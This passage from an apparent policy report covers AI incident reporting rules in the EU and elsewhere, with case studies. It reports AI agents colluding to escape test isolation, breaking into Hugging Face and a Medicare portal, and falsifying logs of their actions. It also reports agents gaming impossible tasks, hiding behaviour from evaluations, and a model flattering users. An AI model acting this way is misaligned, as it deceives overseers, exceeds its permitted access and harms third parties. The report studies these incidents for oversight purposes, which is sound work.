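The Act instructed the Commission to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and asked for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules. The interaction matters a lot in medicine. If the hospital triage tool described earlier counted as a medical device, Article 73 would require reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, and the medical device rules would cover reports of missed heart attacks.

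Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the 33 rejected women. Employers will have to inform applicants that they use a high-risk system, and an applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. But a woman who assumes someone else was better qualified has no particular reason to ask. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to send the report to the developer of a general-purpose model inside the tool, even if the fault started in that model.

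None of these duties would help a job applicant in 2026. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal under equality law, but an employer that finds it in a recruitment tool doesn't yet have to report it under the AI Act.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 has applied to providers of these models since August 2025. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, releasing or using them. They must also protect the models and the machines that run them against attack. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

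The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" is. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A company that signs commits to an initial report within:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a cyberattack by the model or the theft of its weights
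- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The company counts from the day it becomes aware that its model was involved. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should cover the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than California requires. The company keeps the records for at least five years.

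The Code also commits companies to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators access for that purpose. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This should reassure companies a little, but it is much weaker protection than a safe harbour.

The five-day rule may not cover some cybersecurity breaches, because the Act defines a serious incident by its harm and does not list such breaches. If an agent copies a company's private files and damages nothing, the copying must count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of rights if the files contain personal data. The Commission's draft guidance does not clarify this because it excludes incidents with these models (European Commission, 2025). Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had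 to report the Hugging Face breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The best-known incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply to the summer's break-ins. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also warn that the rules don't cover the testing phase.

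The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

The Commission has some good arguments. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from developing a model, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach also seems to have been on the market already. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more advanced model, and that only the more advanced one had not been released.

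The exception for real-world testing is of limited help to the Commission because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials that gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned an isolated test. If a future escape involves only an unreleased model, the Commission will have to rely mostly on Article 55's reference to development, and a court may not accept that reference as sufficient.

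### What companies have reported

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the Hugging Face breach public, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission and praised the cooperation, but gave no details. Commission officials later said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so it would have notified the Commission within three days, inside the Code's five-day limit.

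In spring 2026, agents linked to OpenAI took over DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and used it to exchange messages. Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits. Some messages discussed how to get through evaluation tasks faster and hide certain behaviour, which suggests that the agents were in testing or training. Bénin Web TV's *l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that on 7 September, a few days after Reuters broke the story, Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. He didn't say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before or after the press coverage.

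OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a site that distributes code for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents the lack of a formal report as a failure to follow EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company must report it.

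So the duty to report was operating by September for at least one company, but it produces almost no public data. Everything in this account comes from spokespeople and journalists because the Commission hasn't released the reports.

GovAI adds that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share lessons across the industry. The Code calls for a root-cause analysis, but the company that caused the incident writes it. If OpenAI's analysis of DseWiki contained a warning that Google needed, the AI Office would decide whether to pass it on.

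### How the Commission has used its powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it in the EU. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation.

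Eight days later, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a procedural regulation, took effect. It sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can answer preliminary findings.

The Commission started with its mildest tool, the request for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent the first formal requests on 29 August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, and it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Most of the requests therefore had little to do with incidents.

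The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave more detail in October. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the subjects of an investigation. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

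The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said it planned to do so that month or in January. The case could rest on a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would get around the testing exemption. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

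Bloomberg's sources also say that the Commission contacted the two companies in October, not August. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from a small French technology site, reports two requests to each company, which might explain the difference. It dates the replies to 24 November, about four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. Under the Code's five-day rule, a company should have supplied some of this information in July or August.

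The Commission has yet to show that it will use its stronger powers. By early December it had found no violation and imposed no fine, and there is no public evidence that its questions have led a company to change a product. However, a regulator that has only just gained its powers would normally begin by asking questions, and four months isn't long for a case that may end in court.

Staffing is one constraint on the AI Office. In July the Commission announced 38 more people for the office, along with a confidential tool for whistleblowers, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In October, AFP put the office's total staff at around 125, which Benifei considers nowhere near enough. Access to models is another constraint. AFP reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's model Mythos because of US export controls, and an EU official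 admitted this could happen again. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access, but it can't easily do so when the company is obeying its own government.

On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's panel of independent scientists to discuss loss-of-control incidents and whether people will still be able to monitor future models.

The AI Act's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, and the public can use a complaint tool to report systems within the AI Office's remit. The Commission sent requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta the same day, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

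### South Korea, China, Japan and the United Kingdom

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The table compares the main duties in late 2026.

| Place | What companies must do | Reports of individual incidents | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Monitor systems in use; investigate and correct | Within 2 to 15 days | On paper until December 2027 or August 2028 |
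| EU, systemic-risk models | Assess risks; track incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Operating |
| South Korea | Monitor and respond to safety incidents, for the largest systems | No fixed deadline | On paper, in force since January 2026 |
| China | Stop and correct illegal output; report serious network incidents | Promptly for illegal output; within hours for network incidents | At least on paper, in force |
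| Japan | Nothing under its incident framework, which is voluntary | None under the framework | Published guidance |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | Only under other laws, such as data protection | No bill |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Officials would learn from these submissions how a company prepares for incidents, but the article doesn't require the company to report each incident by a set date.

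The Korean law also has a category of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in recruitment. An operator of the parcel company's hiring tool in Seoul would already need a risk-management plan and human supervision, more than a year before an operator in Europe would. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

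China's rules focus on content and network security. Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures for generative AI requires a company that discovers illegal output from a public service to promptly stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content in China includes much political speech, so a large number of reports could reflect censorship as much as unsafe AI. The measures don't cover AI that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't have applied to the murder tip or the visa applications, which both came from tests.

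A second set of Chinese rules could cover an agent that breaks into another company. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, including software faults as well as attacks, within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. They must also send a fuller report within 30 days of dealing with the incident. The initial deadlines are far shorter than the EU's, but a company can say very little about an AI failure after four hours, so the later report would be more useful for finding the cause.

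Japan has concentrated on whether organisations are ready for an incident. In January 2026 the country's AI Safety Institute published Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which judges an AI system by two questions. Observability is how well people can follow the system's state, data and reasons for its decisions. Controllability is how well they can contain its effects, for instance by stopping one component. The answers give four levels of readiness:

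- *Ideal:* people can observe and control the system.
- *Limited control:* they can see that something is wrong but can't intervene.
- *Limited observation:* they can stop the system but can't find the cause, so they may shut down far more than necessary.
- *Unmanaged:* they can do neither.

The parcel company would be at the third level. It can switch off the hiring tool on 6 March, but it can't tell that employment gaps are the problem without the Danish firm's help. It therefore has to stop using the tool for every vacancy. Better logs would let it disable only that criterion and keep using the tool.

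The framework also allows for incidents that an organisation may treat as ordinary security problems until analysis points to the AI system. In an invented scenario in Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026), a hidden instruction in an outside report leads an agent to ship goods from a warehouse without permission. One supplier blames strange commands and another finds nothing wrong, so managers return to manual work without learning the cause. In a second version, the framework blocks the shipments. The comparison illustrates the idea but is not evidence that it works, because the institute invented both outcomes. The institute calls the framework a concept and leaves detailed procedures for later.

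In September 2026 the United Kingdom had no bill on frontier AI, but other laws there require companies to report some incidents. Companies generally have to report a personal-data breach that puts people at risk to the data-protection regulator within 72 hours, and manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents. An agent that stole patients' records would therefore trigger a report, but one that escaped from a test and touched no personal data probably wouldn't. The UK AI Security Institute can examine models that developers agree to share, but no law requires developers to tell it when something goes wrong.

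## Investigating incidents and sharing the lessons

An investigator has to find out what happened and why, so that the repair fits the cause. After the wholesaler's agent paid a supplier twice, a good investigation would have five steps:

1. *Preserve the evidence.* Before anyone repairs anything, the wholesaler copies the logs to a place the agent can't reach and asks the developer to keep the exact model version.
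2. *Rebuild the sequence of events.* The investigator combines the wholesaler's log with the bank's and sees that the connection broke after the bank had already paid.
3. *Separate the immediate cause from the conditions that allowed it.* The agent mistook a missing confirmation for a failed payment. That could lead to a double payment only because no software checked for duplicates and the agent had the clerk's full access to the account.
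4. *Test the explanation.* In a copy of the payment system, the investigator breaks the connection in 200 trials and leaves it alone in another 200. If the agent pays twice in 30 trials with a broken connection and in none of the others, the explanation is probably right.
5. *Publish what others can use.* Other companies don't need the supplier's name. They need to know that an agent may repeat a payment when a confirmation goes missing, and that a bank can refuse the repeat if every payment carries a unique number.

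### Why an incident may not happen again

An investigator who reruns the agent may see it behave perfectly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Small differences add up over a long task, so an agent that makes 30 decisions, with a 95% chance of repeating each one, will follow the same path only about 21% of the time.

The developer may also have since updated the model, or the bank may have fixed its server. If several agents influenced each other, rerunning only one leaves out the messages it got from the others.

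Starting from the log is often better. The investigator gives the model everything the agent had read and written before the second payment, then lets it continue several hundred times. This shows roughly how likely the mistake was. The investigator can also change one detail, such as the wording of the error message, and see whether the agent still pays twice. But this works only with a complete log and the exact model the agent used.

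### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test in which OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws in a set of tasks called ExploitGym. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also in public use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended each agent to work in isolation without internet access, but the agents could all fetch software from the same internal store.

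The timeline combines dates from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
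| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of the store, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
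| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the link public |

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, using software in which a language model separates real threats from routine security alerts. Its staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the log was full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on the company's own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

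OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face indirectly. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert revealed that agents were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same event.

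OpenAI identified its agents nine days after they broke in and 23 days after on-call staff decided not to stop the earlier test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. On 27 June, the people who received the alert worked out what the agents were doing, so the failure that day was the decision that followed.

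OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood. And an earlier alert helps only if someone stops the agents. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

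### What the outside investigators found

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page joint analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

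Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They divided up the work on the message board, and some agreed to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers that the test software looked for, but they didn't use them, because they believed the software would also check how they had obtained the answers. They broke into another company partly to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented, as far as Wijk and colleagues understand.

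#### Access and its limits

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke with nine researchers in some depth, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

They had planned to spend two days there, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and eventually supplied a much fuller set. To check that it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

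There was still a lot that they could not examine:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the early incidents in training and the later attack on its own systems.
- The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.
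- The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Locking the research model away was a sensible way to contain it, but it prevented the outsiders from resuming its transcripts at the point where an agent decided to join the attack. OpenAI kept the model, so someone could still run that experiment in a better-isolated environment.

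OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published analysis. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. An investigator who didn't need an invitation would not have had this worry.

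Three people could not read transcripts that long, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' view of events. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents lied but could not rule it out. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check.

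#### Where the two reports disagree

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. The two reports differ on three points.

*Why the agents attacked.* OpenAI describes agents that wanted to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who are outside OpenAI, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test software scored answers, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. If so, removing every answer from Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main motive. This explanation fits the messages better than OpenAI's, although Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to sort tens of thousands of them.

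OpenAI says it observed no tampering by agents that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. For example, a transcript could show one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, but Wijk and colleagues believed they had the real transcripts. Comparing those transcripts with an independent record of the same commands would show whether the agents had altered them.

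Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the test's creators that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures could be right if models sometimes found the correct answer by a forbidden route, because OpenAI would then count some impossible tasks as solved.

OpenAI also found that these 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the breach, although hard tasks also keep agents working longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

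OpenAI identified training as another contributing condition, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. For example, one agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to do it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This explanation is convincing, but the outsiders could not check it because their scope did not include training.

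After the breach, OpenAI tested whether its usual product instructions and software would have made a difference. In preliminary experiments, these safeguards could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the lighter instructions used in testing contributed to the attack.

Explanations also changed as the investigation continued. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", but a week later it said it had never planned to release the model. In late July a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The best account of why the agents acted as they did came a month later, after outsiders had read the messages.

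### The Medicare portal in Australia

Hugging Face could compare its own evidence with OpenAI's, but Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not know it had anything to investigate.

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent that was not in public use and lacked the usual safeguards broke into a portal for Medicare statistics while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that this happened during an evaluation, although UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* refers to training.

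The detailed timeline comes from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes four delays:

- OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs.
- It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public and wrote about a "security vulnerability".
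- Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September.
- The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the Australian government also lost time. Services Australia classified the breach as "low impact". That was reasonable given the data involved, but it did not reflect the significance of an AI agent breaking into a government system without being told to. The agency's security chief had put off contacting the AI Safety Institute while his staff verified and repaired the flaw.

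A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to know more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he now thinks it is better to tell those affected early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

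The inquiry's chair called the breach "utterly unacceptable". In a letter to the Prime Minister on 12 October, she and her deputy recommended independent audits and clear reporting deadlines. On 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety standards, prompt incident reports and a new regulator. Later that month the inquiry published its final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises.

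The inquiry wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Companies that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, which matters for Australia because OpenAI is based in the United States. Regulators could not use information from certain compulsory reports to penalise a company, but they could investigate independently and penalise it for what they found. These proposals are not yet law, so they remain at the first stage of adoption.

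### Who should investigate

The developer has to do some of the investigating, because it holds the evidence and can act within minutes. The table compares the candidates for checking the developer's account.

| Investigator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Direct access to logs, models and staff | Judges its own mistakes | Operating |
| Invited evaluator | A separate view of the evidence | The developer can limit the questions and the data | Used for the Hugging Face breach |
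| Embedded evaluator | Already knows the systems when an incident happens | Depends on the developer's cooperation | Operating at Anthropic |
| Outside auditor | Can compare practice with a fixed standard | May visit too rarely to see an incident develop | Mostly promises |
| Accident board | Can demand evidence without an invitation | Needs a law, money and specialist staff | Operates in aviation, not in AI |

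An advantage of METR's arrangement with Anthropic is that its embedded evaluators are already in place when something goes wrong. At OpenAI, the outsiders arrived more than two weeks after the attack and had to learn how the systems worked while they investigated. Embedded evaluators might have heard about the alert on 27 June and argued for stopping the test. But they might become friendly with the people whose work they judge, so rotating them would be wise.

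Two California bills, in their 2025 versions, would strengthen AI auditing. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to assess and certify AI models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state from 2027 and let people report misconduct by auditors. The bills could make auditors more trustworthy, but neither was designed to send a team to a developer after an incident.

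The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP. It is voluntary, so a company that refused to show its auditor the logs of an embarrassing incident would break its commitment but not the law. British evaluators also depend on companies' consent. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, published by the Society for Computers & Law, reports that a parliamentary committee wants a new regulator with legal power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims.

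An accident board would have the strongest powers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline wants it to. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, but the board writes the analysis. Companies can be candid more easily because the board cannot impose fines and victims cannot use its reports as evidence when they sue for damages.

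An AI accident board would need to investigate selectively. Information Age reported that, in the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents. At that rate, a year's review would cost over $180 million. A board could leave the broad search to developers, check samples of it, and investigate only the most serious cases itself. It would need legal power to preserve logs and run the model under supervision in those cases. GovAI says the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

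### Getting the lessons to others

Public disclosure has the clearest record of helping others find problems. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to run the search that found Claude's break-ins. Ordinary security reporting also worked. OpenAI told the maker of the software store about the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited and helped test the fixes, which could protect other companies that use the software.

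Some lessons are too dangerous to publish immediately, because criminals could use them as instructions. Companies can share these through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The forum's slides for a US government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three subjects for sharing: weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that breaks out of a test without being told to does not clearly fit any of these, although its hacking ability would fit the third. The slides give no example of a warning that led a company to change something.

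The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting and advises against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. The Medicare case shows the harm in waiting for that analysis. A short first warning followed by a fuller report would alert others early and still leave time for thorough analysis.

NIST held that workshop on 14 May 2026, and more than 400 people took part. In their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident: attacks on AI systems, and harm from AI misuse or malfunction. The Hugging Face breach shows why responders may need guidance on both at once, because Hugging Face had to repel the intrusion and OpenAI had to explain why its models had carried it out.

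In its later road map, NIST plans to update its main guide on responding to computer incidents and may add a part on AI malfunctions. It also plans a "community of interest" where organisations would exchange lessons and practise their responses, and a smaller group for organisations that build or test highly capable agents. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines for any of this. The community had not yet been set up, so there are no results to judge.

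The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that countries can record incidents in the same way. If Australia and the EU both used it, an official could check whether two reports described the same fault. But the framework does not require anyone to submit a report, and the OECD's own monitor still takes its entries from the news.

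The US government announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping. The announcement put the channel at the second stage of adoption, on paper. It could be valuable if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system during a test. Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack and would need a credible explanation within hours, whereas Australia waited almost 12 weeks for OpenAI's first email.

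## Correcting deployed systems through rollbacks, recalls and pauses

Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so staff no longer have to argue for a pause.

Other companies can also decide in advance when they will act. Suppose staff at the pharmacy chain whose chatbot gave a father the wrong dose of syrup check 200 dosing answers a day and normally find one error. The chain could decide to act on any day when they find five or more, which would happen by chance about once in nine months. If the error rate rose from 0.5% to 3%, the staff would have about a 70% chance of reaching that threshold on the first day, and more than a 90% chance within two days. A threshold of three would catch the change sooner but cause a false alarm about every 12 days.

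A pharmacy that runs a chatbot should decide in advance how many errors will lead it to switch the chatbot off, because once errors appear someone usually has a reason to wait, such as a product launch or an unfinished investigation. It should also name the person who decides. A duty pharmacist can judge whether a dose is dangerous and has less reason than the website manager to keep the chatbot running. Whoever decides needs a deputy at weekends and the technical means to switch the chatbot off.

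| Measure | At the pharmacy | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block any answer that gives a dose in millilitres | Misses a dose in teaspoons, and blocks correct answers too |
| Restrict access | Let only pharmacists ask about doses | Parents lose the service at night, when they may need it most |
| Restore an earlier version | Go back to last month's model | Brings back that version's faults; the developer may have retired it |
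| Withdraw | Take the chatbot off the website | Everyone loses it, including people it served well |
| Pause | Stop work on the next version until the cause is clear | Does nothing for customers of the current version |

A company can use a quick measure to gain time for a better one, for instance by adding a filter within the hour and restoring an earlier version the next day. The European Commission can also restrict a model, and California's officials have asked for the power to order a shutdown. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have already downloaded it.

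The pharmacy then has to check that the measure worked and add the father's question, with variants for other medicines and strengths, to the tests it runs before every update. Repairs can fail quickly, as OpenAI's rebuilt software store did within a day.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

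OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

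A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up to a fault. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the candid answer gets the higher total when

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w,

which is true only if w is below 1/3. Suppose that three changes each raise w by 0.12. Any one or two of them leave the candid answer ahead, but all three bring w to 0.36, and training then favours flattery.

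#### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways before release. Its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

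OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users with the new model seemed to like it. The test was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn such ratings, so a model that flattered users would be expected to score well.

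The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off, although they talked about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

#### Noticing the fault and withdrawing the update

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Many users soon complained that ChatGPT praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The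 episode lasted about five days.

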